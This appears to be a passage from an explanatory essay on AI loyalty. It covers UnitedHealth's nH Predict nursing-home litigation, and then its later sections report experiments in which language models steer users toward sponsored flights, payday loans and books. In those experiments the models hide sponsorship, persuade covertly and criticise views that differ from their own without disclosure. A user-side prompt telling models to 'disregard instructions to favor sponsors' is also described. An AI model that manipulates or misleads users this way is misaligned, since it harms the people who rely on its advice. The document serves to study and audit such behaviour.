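Aguirre, Dempsey, Surden and Reiner propose a general standard of loyalty for AI systems in *AI Loyalty* (2020). They observe that people assume a doctor or lawyer is on their side and may assume the same about a digital assistant, although companies often build conflicts of interest into such products. They define an AI system as loyal to the degree that it minimizes conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent and puts its user's interests first. They want designers to consider loyalty from the start, alongside values such as fairness and privacy.

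They also expect loyal products to have a commercial advantage because customers would prefer them. That seems right when customers can recognize loyalty. But Schwab attracted clients by advertising that its service had no advisory or hidden fees, and a competitor that openly charged a fee would have looked more expensive.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, put more emphasis on who controls the software. They discuss AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can plan and carry out tasks such as shopping. A "platform agent" belongs to a company that stands between users and sellers, and it acts in that company's business interests. An "agent advocate" acts only for its user and could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud.

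Their paper separates three questions about any intermediary: whether it represents one party or goes back and forth between several, whether it advances its client's interests or someone else's, and whether it only carries messages or determines what deals are possible. Schwab's robo-adviser represented one party but partly advanced another's interests. A PBM goes back and forth between manufacturers and plans, may take a share from both, and controls which drugs patients can get on good terms. A promise to represent the patient would answer only the first question.

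Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to dominate by default. Large platforms already have the users, data on how those users work, and billions invested in AI that they need to recoup. People who delegate their shopping will also have fewer chances to notice that an agent favors its owner's products, and an agent that has learned their habits over years will be hard to leave. To make advocates viable, Kapoor and colleagues call for public access to computing power and to models that platforms don't own, open technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

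In health care, an advocate could compare a pharmacy's price with others nearby, or check a refusal against the plan's written rules. It would have much less power than a shopping agent, because it can't take a patient's business elsewhere during the plan year. If the insurer covers only one clinic, even a loyal agent will recommend that clinic. The advocate also needs data that the insurer may hold, which is one reason the paper's proposal for open standards matters as much as its proposal for loyal models.

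### One model, conflicting clients

A common objection to these proposals is that a single model can't be loyal to several parties whose interests conflict. If loyalty means saving a party as much money as possible, then in the earlier insulin example, a model advising on a patient's deductible fill should choose the $300 version for the employer's sake and the $100 version for the patient's. No set of weights puts both parties first, and a compromise would only determine how much each should lose.

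Kapoor and colleagues propose giving each party its own representative. That would have helped Google's publishers, because the operator of an independent ad server would have had no reason to tell AdX the price to beat. Separate copies of one model could in principle represent different parties, provided that they don't share confidential information and their developer hasn't trained them all to favor the same side.

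When a patient's agent asks for a treatment and the plan's agent opposes it, someone still has to apply the plan's rules and decide. The law has long set duties for people who make such decisions. A trustee who manages one fund for several heirs can't maximize each heir's share but must treat them impartially. Under ERISA, a plan's fiduciary must likewise serve the members as a group, which can mean refusing one member an ineffective treatment to keep premiums affordable for the rest.

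An approval model could follow the same principle by weighing the sick member's claim against the other members' money, and it could reasonably refuse some requests. It should give the owner's profit no weight, because the owner isn't a member. In a fully insured plan, though, a refusal benefits the owner first, and members share in the savings only if they later get lower premiums or a rebate. An insurer that defends a refusal as loyalty to its other members should be able to show that they received the savings.

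## A disputed case: predicting when nursing-home care should end

UnitedHealthcare's decisions to stop paying for nursing-home care have drawn more attention than most coverage refusals. After leaving the hospital, an older patient may move to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. A program called nH Predict estimates how long the patient will stay there. Several families say that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off care that patients still needed. UnitedHealth says that the program doesn't make coverage decisions. No one disputes that staff used the program, but the two sides disagree about how its estimates affected those decisions.

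### What the tool estimates

NaviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, manages post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) for Medicare Advantage insurers. Humana has used naviHealth since 2017, and UnitedHealthcare began using it in July 2019. Optum bought naviHealth in May 2020. UnitedHealth renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

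According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict estimates each patient's length of stay, likely improvement in physical function, amount of therapy, risk of returning to the hospital, and need for help afterward. It also reports where similar patients went next. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the tool's database contains about six million past patients.

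If insurers cut some of those past stays short, the estimates may understate how long patients need care, as in the earlier example of a forecast retrained on shortened stays.

### How an estimate can set the date

NaviHealth has about 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who follow patients during their stays. A coordinator can approve more days but can't refuse them. Each doubtful case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. UnitedHealth Group says that only these physicians deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

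But coordinators do use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies. The estimate can therefore affect when a physician considers ending coverage, even if the physician never sees it. If each review carried a 5 percent chance of wrongly ending a stay, a patient reviewed four times would face a risk of about 19 percent.

There are good reasons to review nursing-home stays and to predict how long they will last. Medicare pays for a skilled nursing facility only while the patient needs daily skilled care, so someone has to check whether that need continues. An early estimate of when the stay will end gives the family time to arrange help at home.

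Staff targets would give the estimate much more influence over when care ends. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, cites reporting by Stat that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 17-day estimate, 1 percent is about four hours. Patients' recoveries vary far more than that, so staff would find a target for each patient almost impossible to meet without controlling when patients leave. A target for a coordinator's average would allow more variation, but short stays would still have to offset long ones. Either would turn the forecast into a target, as in the earlier nursing-home example.

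*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient who entered a facility on June 3, 2019 with a projected stay of 16.6 days. The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day. This happened before naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare, so if the estimate did determine the date of the denial, common ownership wasn't necessary for that to happen.

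### What the families claim and how UnitedHealth answers

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued in November 2023. They want to represent everyone in UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans who has lost benefits because of nH Predict since November 2019.

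In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. In its plan documents, UnitedHealth said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The families say the company handed those decisions to nH Predict.

The case is mainly about who made the decisions and only indirectly about whose interests they served. UnitedHealth could win by showing that physicians made every denial, even if the timing of reviews and pressure on staff favored the insurer. It could also lose over a medically correct denial. UnitedHealth argues that seeking profit is normal business and cannot by itself prove bad faith. That may be sound contract law, but it does not show how much weight the system gave to the insurer's savings.

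UnitedHealth's account of admissions to nursing facilities is less clear than its account of stays. According to notes in a January 2022 UnitedHealthcare presentation about naviHealth, coordinators complete nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is in the hospital. It isn't clear who wrote the notes or for whom. UnitedHealth told the Senate subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. In its 2026 court filing, the company said coordinators hadn't used the tool for any part of admission reviews since May 2023. This implies they used it for some part before then, though not necessarily to refuse anyone.

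### Denials before and after

The Senate staff obtained figures that insurers don't have to publish. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 percent of requests for admission to post-acute facilities in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its refusal rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3 percent in 2019 to 7.6 percent in 2022.

The table gives the rates by type of facility. The figures in the last column are the subcommittee's rates multiplied by the number of requests, so they are approximate.

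| Type of facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Added denials, 2019 to 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled nursing facility | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% | 31,300 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% | 18,100 |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% | 2,800 |
| All three | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% | 52,300 |

UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict for the second and third types of facility, and the families offered the court no evidence that it does. Yet those facilities account for about 40 percent of the added denials. Something other than the tool probably raised denials there, and it could have raised them at skilled nursing facilities too.

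Several changes could explain the increase in denials. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare moved the management of post-acute care for its Medicare members to naviHealth, which brought new staff and procedures as well as software. That year the insurer was also testing a different model, which sorted requests into those that could be approved automatically and those that needed a reviewer. Early tests of that model increased denials, which the company attributed to evidence that reviewers had previously missed. UnitedHealthcare had used nH Predict since mid-2019, but the largest increases in denials came in 2021 and 2022, so the timing fits nH Predict poorly as an explanation.

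The pandemic or some other industry-wide change is a less likely explanation. At skilled nursing facilities, Humana's refusal rate fell from 7.1 percent in 2019 to 6.3 percent in 2022, while CVS's rose from 18.8 to 19.7 percent. UnitedHealthcare's rate had been unusually low and rose to between the other two. This is good evidence that UnitedHealthcare changed its own practices, but we can infer little from it about which change mattered or whether the old rate was too low.

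All these figures also concern admissions, while Lokken's family objects to how a stay ended. In 2026 two senators asked UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana for more relevant data. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* reproduces the letter to Humana, in which the senators ask how many patients received notices ending their coverage, how long they had stayed, how many appealed, how many won, and how soon those who won got another notice. Comparing the timing of the notices with the tool's estimates would be a much better test than the change in admissions.

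### Why 90 percent is not an error rate

The lawsuit's best-known claim is that patients won about 90 percent of their appeals, which news stories and social media posts often call the algorithm's error rate. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed.

Out of 10,000 denials, those figures would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. No one would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. The error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 percent, if all of them were right, to 99.98 percent, if all were wrong.

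Patients who appeal aren't a random sample. They may have stronger cases or better records, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, especially if they have no family to help, so the reversal rate could instead be too low. An insurer may also reverse a denial because it has received new records. Even a wrong denial doesn't show that the forecast was inaccurate, since the staff could have misused a good estimate.

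In 2026, the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services published better data on appeals. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, covers 19 insurers' decisions on admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients or their providers appealed 18 percent of denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those. So about 17 percent of all denials were wrong or at least not worth defending, and it is mostly unknown whether the other 83 percent were correct.

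NaviHealth handled half of the requests. It denied 14 percent of them, while insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11 percent and other contractors denied 9 percent. Insurers reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's denials on appeal. These numbers are strong grounds for criticizing naviHealth's reviews. But if UnitedHealth's account is right, coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for admissions a year earlier, so a reversal rate above 90 percent can occur without the tool.

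Reversal rates also vary with the type of care. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that insurers reversed 36 percent of appealed denials for long-term acute care hospitals and 43 percent for inpatient rehabilitation. NaviHealth's denial rates at those facilities were 73 and 68 percent, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A low reversal rate doesn't prove that denials are sound either, because the rate depends on who appeals and how strictly the insurer reconsiders its denials.

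### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on which internal documents the families could see. The table lists the main rulings in the *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) and what each kind of evidence might show about the system's objective.

| Evidence | Ruling | What it might reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool's development goals and expected benefits, and who built it | Granted | What its makers wanted it to do |
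| Savings on post-acute claims that UnitedHealth projected when it bought naviHealth | Granted | What the owner expected to gain |
| Coordinators' and medical directors' evaluations, pay and discipline | Granted | Whether staff had reasons to follow the estimate |
| The internal AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and its members | Granted | What the company knew and who could have objected |
| Source code, rules, underlying data and medical guidelines | Refused | Whether the estimates run short, and for whom |
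| The companies' overall value, revenue and profits | Refused | How much the savings mattered to the group |

UnitedHealth wanted to exclude documents from before July 2019, when it started using the tool. Elkins allowed requests for documents going back to 2017, because a change in training, incentives or denials could be evidence of what the tool did. UnitedHealth must also name the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients, so the families' lawyers can ask them how they used the estimates.

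She refused the source code and data because she wasn't persuaded that they mattered to a contract claim about who made the decisions. Emails and bonus plans may well be more useful than code for that claim, because if managers told coordinators to enforce the estimate, the instruction wouldn't appear in the model. But without the data, the families can't easily tell whether UnitedHealth misused a neutral forecast or whether the forecast itself was too low.

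The case is still far from trial. *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (Elkins, 2026) gave UnitedHealth longer to produce the documents. A second order that May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), gave the families until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent the whole class and set a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027. Those dates may change, because on September 1 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended a deadline for the families' experts to October 14 and told both sides to propose changes to the rest of the schedule. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

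At the same hearing, Elkins let UnitedHealth add a "filed-rate" defense, based on a doctrine that generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that regulators have approved. The defense responds to the families' argument that members overpaid for their plans because they were promised decisions by clinicians. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the families have asked for the bids UnitedHealth submits to Medicare, which contain the calculations behind each plan's premium. UnitedHealth at first declined to produce them. Members received some of the savings if the bids assumed shorter nursing-home stays and therefore lower premiums, but the owner probably kept more if the bids assumed longer stays than the company expected.

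### What the owner gains

Medicare paid an average of about $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2022 and $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits, according to the Senate staff. At those prices, an insurer saves about $12,700 when a patient goes home instead. Any insurer therefore has a financial motive to send patients home, whether or not it owns other businesses.

UnitedHealth also sells home care, having bought the home-health companies LHC Group in 2023 and Amedisys in 2025. If its own agency provides the visits and keeps $300 of the $1,907 as profit, the group gains about $13,000 instead of $12,700, so owning the agency strengthens its financial incentive by only about 2 percent.

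That changes if the insurer is below the minimum medical loss ratio. Its rebate would then rise by the $12,700 it saved on care, but the group would keep the agency's $300, so owning the agency would be its only motive for sending the patient home.

The evidence that UnitedHealth has moved patients from nursing facilities to home care is suggestive but incomplete. In naviHealth's first full year of managing post-acute care, UnitedHealthcare processed more than four times as many home health requests as the year before. The company told the Senate subcommittee that it had begun requiring approval for some home care that hadn't previously needed it, and that patients had come to prefer recovering at home. The data don't show how many of these patients had first been refused a nursing facility.

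NaviHealth also tried to limit home care through a program in Georgia that aimed to save money by reducing the number of home visits per patient. This served the insurer but would have cut the revenue of any agency paid by the visit, including one with the same owner. The group's interest in home care therefore depends on who provides it and how the insurer pays for it.

A shorter stay isn't always bad for the patient. Medicare patients owe a daily copayment after 20 days, and many would rather be at home. The Senate report acknowledges studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care and did as well as other patients or better. The weight the system implicitly gives to the insurer's and the patient's interests would be clearest in cases where going home saves the insurer money but the patient isn't ready.

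### Rules on algorithms in coverage decisions

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, tightened its rules for private plans in 2024. A plan can refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient doesn't meet traditional Medicare's criteria for care there. In a memo that February, CMS said plans may use AI to help predict the length of a stay but must base the decision on "the individual patient's circumstances".

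This forbids insurers from ending coverage just because a patient has reached the predicted day, but it does less to keep the prediction from subtly influencing a reviewer's judgment. The Senate staff objected that CMS hadn't explained how plans should prevent that influence. They recommended that insurers disclose how they use predictive tools and that the committees overseeing these reviews write rules to protect reviewers' independence. CMS had earlier declined to make insurers report which software they used in a decision because it thought the burden outweighed the benefit.

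Some states have gone further. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or other qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. It also bars insurers' tools from relying solely on data about groups of patients. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 bans the use of automated systems to make denials, even in part. These laws probably do little for patients like Lokken, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, just as it overrode most of the families' claims.

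The federal and state rules mainly require that a qualified person consider the individual patient. They don't require an insurer to disclose that it shares an owner with the company that made the tool, what targets that company sets for its staff, or whether the owner also sells the recommended alternative. A physician employed by UnitedHealth could review a case on a date that UnitedHealth's software suggested, and send the patient home with care from a UnitedHealth agency, without breaking any of these rules.

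The inspector general has recommended that CMS collect data on every request, including the type of care and the contractor that handled it. Regulators could then compare naviHealth's denial rates for UnitedHealthcare and for unaffiliated insurers. A higher rate for UnitedHealthcare among similar patients would be some evidence that ownership affects naviHealth's decisions, while equal rates would suggest that it treats all its insurance clients much the same.

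## Language models that answer to a company and a user

nH Predict gives staff a number, and the staff decide what to do with it. An assistant built on a language model can talk to the patient directly, and the company that runs it can change its advice by editing a sentence. Researchers have tested what models do when the company's instructions conflict with the user's interests, mostly with flights, books and other shopping.

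### Where the instructions come from

A model in an insurer's app takes instructions from three parties. Its developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains it to behave in certain ways, the insurer writes the system prompt, and the member types a question.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its versions from late 2025, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then the user's. If the business limits the model to certain topics, a user generally can't lift the limit. The document also says that the model shouldn't pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself, but a business can still tell the model to promote the business's products.

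Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, compares a business that deploys Claude to a fairly trusted employer. Under the constitution, Claude should follow an instruction that plausibly has a legitimate business reason. The business can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against their basic interests, for example by having Claude manipulate them with false urgency. Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight in its advice.

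Under either document, an insurer could probably tell the model to mention its sister company's pharmacy first. The documents are less clear about what the model should do if that pharmacy costs the patient $40 more and the patient hasn't asked about alternatives. Both AI companies revise these documents, which describe how a model should behave and aren't evidence of how it actually behaves.

Commercial influence can also arrive through the tools a model uses, such as a program that looks up nearby pharmacies. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched the results that such tools return and found evidence of ads on only 0.57 percent of 101,363 openly accessible tool servers. But just 9.3 percent of the ads they collected had an explicit "sponsored" label, and about two-thirds of the links hid their destination, so a model trying to serve the user could pass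 on a paid suggestion without detecting it. Similarly, an insurer's assistant could follow an impartial system prompt and still favor the owner's clinics because its search tool listed them first.

### A sponsored flight at twice the price

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from seven families as assistants on a flight-booking site. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model received details of two similar flights. The sponsoring airline's flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $699. The paper calls the sponsored flight nearly twice as expensive, but at the midpoints of the two ranges it costs about 2.25 times as much.

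The system prompt encouraged the model to favor the sponsors without requiring it. One version read "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". Another included an instruction to "guide customers towards purchasing" the sponsors' flights, and a third cited company guidelines that recommended favoring the sponsors. The wording made no significant difference.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer asked to book the cheaper airline by name, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway and, if so, whether it disclosed the sponsorship. The table averages their results across types of customer and prompt.

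| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up after the customer had chosen another | Hid the sponsorship when it did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 98% |

The model that recommended the sponsor least often was also the least likely to disclose the sponsorship, so a single score for loyalty would mislead. Claude's 74 percent comes from the detailed results, while the paper's text gives figures of 28 to 50 percent. Across all models in this experiment, 65 percent of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight hid the sponsorship and 21 percent hid the price. The researchers found no false statements about either flight.

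Models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers 64 percent of the time and to poorer ones 49 percent of the time. Wealth may not explain the whole gap, because the well-off customers were mostly traveling for pleasure, while the poorer ones had a family emergency or an urgent problem at home. Letting the models reason before answering raised the rate for well-off customers by 17.5 percentage points and had no clear overall effect for poorer ones.

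The travel blog View from the Wing, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, argues that the cheapest flight isn't always the best for the customer. That objection is weaker here because the schedules were similar, though some travelers would pay more for a particular airline. The blog also objects that the experiment only shows models following instructions, which is usually what people want from them. This is a correct reply to anyone who thinks the study caught real chatbots steering their users. But a company that owns both the assistant and one of the options could write the same kind of instruction, and most of these models would often have followed it.

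When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's best interests, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90 percent of the time. A company therefore can't assume, without testing, that an instruction to put members first will work.

### Commission against the customer's cost

Wu and colleagues also estimated how much the models' choices depended on each side's gain. They told the model the customer's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and the site's commission, which was 1, 10 or 20 percent of the ticket price. They then fitted this formula to the choices:

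log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = a + β × (cheap price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission in dollars

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the model recommends the flight divided by the chance that it doesn't. β measures the model's sensitivity to the customer's cost, γ measures its sensitivity to the site's commission, and a is its remaining tendency to recommend the flight. The researchers put the two gains on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation, which measures how much it typically varies across the trials.

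Their estimates for models that reasoned first imply the following chances of recommending the sponsored flight.

| Model | Average conditions | Customer's cost one standard deviation higher | Commission one standard deviation higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 18% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | under 1% | 9% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67% | 48% | 72% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 66% | 59% | 70% |

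All four models responded more to the customer's cost than to the commission, but this doesn't mean that they put the customer first, because much of their behavior depended on the starting tendency, a. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight almost every time, regardless of the cost or commission, and Claude 4.5 Opus never recommended it when it reasoned before answering.

Changing the commission had little effect on most of these models' choices, so they gave it little implicit weight. They seem to have responded mainly to the request to favor sponsors, and hardly to how much the site would earn. The person who wrote the request had already decided that the commission was worth the customer's extra cost. An auditor who varied only the commission could conclude that it had no influence, even though it was the reason for the request.

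The formula is a limited measure of harm. It divides the customer's extra cost by their wealth, so an extra $750 counts 500 times as much for someone with $400 as for someone with $200,000. It also explains little of the variation in most models' choices.

### A replication and three hidden errors

In *Just Ask for a Table* (May 2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten models with public weights and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Their first attempt, based on the original paper's description, went wrong in three ways that produced no error message.

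- The judge, a language model that classified the replies, had a limit of 64 tokens (short pieces of text). Judges that reasoned first used up the limit before answering, so the software marked every reply "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 percent, when the original results implied about 65 percent.
- Some models put their answer in a field meant for reasoning. The software saved an empty reply and never judged it.
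- The judge could read the models' private reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring" from the system prompt. It counted this as telling the customer, so the rate of hidden sponsorship came out at 3 percent, compared with about 96 percent in the original.

The choice of judge still affected the results after these repairs. On the same 1,000 replies from the open models, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47 percent with GPT-4o as the judge, 65 percent with gpt-oss-120b and 71 percent with GPT-4o mini. If an insurer or regulator reported one such percentage without publishing the judge's instructions, outsiders could check very little.

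With GPT-4o as the judge, three of the 12 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, compared with 18 of 23 in the original study. The two studies tested mostly different models, so this doesn't contradict the first result, but the finding that most models favor the sponsor more than half the time is weaker than it first appeared. The finding that models often favor the sponsor held up well, with rates from 17 to 81 percent.

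Maier and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5's starting tendency, at 0.81, closely matches the original 0.86. But their figure is in log-odds and corresponds to a 69 percent chance, while the original is a probability of 86 percent. The replication does support the finding that commission has a weak effect. Raising commission from 1 to 20 percent changed GPT-3.5's rate by only a few points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points.

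### What a customer can do

The replication adds a test of four short requests a customer could make. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight after these requests.

| Customer's request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
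| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request worked best, but the paper's title overstates how much the table helped. That request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and this instruction worked almost as well without a table. A fair test of the table would leave out the instruction about price.

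A patient would find it harder to use this defense, because "cheapest" is a poor rule for choosing a surgeon, though a reasonable one for choosing between similar flights. The customer in the experiment also benefited from a complete list of options, which an insurer's search tool might not provide.

In the worst case for users, Wu and colleagues told models to promote two payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". The users needed money for rent, car repairs or, in one version, a younger brother's insulin. Nine of ten models suggested the loans in at least 60 percent of replies. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so a model can refuse this kind of promotion.

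Maier and colleagues found payday-loan promotion in 96 percent of the open models' replies and in all 200 from the OpenAI models. They counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would count as promotion. They read 30 replies and estimated that such errors were below 2 percent, but finding none in 30 is compatible with a rate of up to about 10 percent. Even at that rate, most of the replies must have been real promotions. Neither study tested whether a request from the user would have prevented the promotions.

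### How well steering works on people

The flight experiments measured what models recommended, and real customers might have ignored those recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people used either a search page or a chatbot to choose an e-book to receive. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Afterward they asked participants whether they had noticed any books being promoted and, if so, which ones. The last column gives the average share of a participant's guesses that were right, counting people who noticed no promotion as zero.

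| How the site promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

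Putting a book first had little effect, unlike on the airline screens, but when the chatbot tried to persuade people, they chose the promoted books at nearly three times the rate seen on the search page. The labels made no statistically significant difference to people's choices, which is a problem for rules that rely on disclosure, like those in the Schwab case. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made it less persuasive but harder to detect.

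The experiment shows how much influence a chatbot can have, but it doesn't show that the influence did harm. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the rest. When they learned about the promotion, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points. The experiment didn't test what happens when the promoted option is worse, as when an insurer steers members to a more expensive clinic.

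### Steering with a question

A company can also influence a recommendation by choosing what the assistant asks. Suppose the company's clinic has evening hours, an independent clinic has a much shorter wait, and both have parking. The assistant asks the patient, "Which matters more to you, evening hours or parking?" A patient who cares most about the wait can truthfully answer "evening hours", and the assistant then recommends the company's clinic.

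In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) tested this on a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol. The model chose one question to ask a simulated shopper about two products. In a separate step, the same model read the answer and recommended a product, without being told which one had a sponsor. Across 40 cases, it recommended the sponsored product 40 percent of the time after a neutral question. The rate was the same when gpt-6-sol was told that the platform would benefit from one product but that it should remain helpful. The rate rose to 70 percent when the model was explicitly told to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's.

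The mild instruction changed no choices. That is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that newer models would resist the flight site's prompt, because Li's model was choosing a question to ask the shopper, and the products were simple sets of invented scores. The stronger instruction left the shopper worse off in 12 of the 40 cases and better off in none. A model that judged a sample of 20 conversations still found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. An auditor who removed the owner's name from the recommendation step would also miss the bias, because it was in the question.

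Li also cites *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), in which Wadi and Ma varied which party an AI shopping agent represented and reported that the assigned role induced sponsorship bias. An insurer makes a similar choice when it describes its assistant in the prompt as "UnitedHealthcare's representative" or "the member's advocate", even if the rest of the prompt is the same.

### Steering toward a model's own opinion

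A model's advice can be one-sided even if no one has paid to influence it. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 220 questions with no agreed answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first forced each model to pick a side, then asked it in new conversations to argue for a given side or to help a user who already leaned one way.

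Judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, where +4 meant strong support for the side the model had picked. Suppose the model's reply scores +3 when the user agrees with that side and +1 when the user disagrees. The average, 2, measures how strongly the replies support the model's own position, and half the difference, 1, measures how far they shift toward the user's.

When asked to argue a side, all six models did so almost perfectly, whichever side they had picked themselves. When asked to help the user think the question through, they criticized the user's position without balance in 46 percent of replies if it conflicted with their own pick, and in 16 percent if it matched. In 85 percent of these critical replies, the model didn't disclose that it had a view.

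The models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed its view in 42 percent of its critical replies, and Grok 4.6 did so in 1 percent. On public policy, three models mostly followed the user, two usually gave no verdict, and Grok pushed its own position.

These questions were about opinions rather than products, and a model's forced choice may not reflect a settled view. But the experiment shows a weakness in auditing an assistant by asking it to argue for a competitor. An insurer could demonstrate that its assistant can make a fair case for an outside clinic on request, and the assistant might still favor the insurer's own clinic when a patient simply asked for advice.

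### A simulated market

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a platform and its sellers learning to exploit an AI shopper's biases. "Vertical" here refers to a platform and separate sellers, not to common ownership. The shopper is a fixed formula rather than a language model. It combines quality, price and several biases, such as a preference for products near the top of the list. Affonso set the biases to match measurements of real models, one of which chose from the top half of a list 77 percent of the time.

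The simulated platform could rank products by quality or by what sellers paid, and sellers could make their descriptions more manipulative. The platform and the sellers each learned by trial and error which choices earned them the most.

| Who learned | Change in consumers' gain |
| --- | --- |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

Sellers' tricks helped consumers slightly when the platform ranked by quality, because the better sellers could afford more of them. The tricks did great harm when payment alone determined the ranking. Affonso describes the change from help to harm as a switch, but he tested no mixture between two-thirds payment and all payment, so it could be more gradual.

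The simulation shows how two separate forms of steering can reinforce each other. It isn't evidence of how much consumers lose in any real market, because the harm depends on the biases Affonso wrote into the shopper. When he removed the preference for list position and left only the response to manipulative descriptions, consumers gained instead of losing.

### From sponsors to owners

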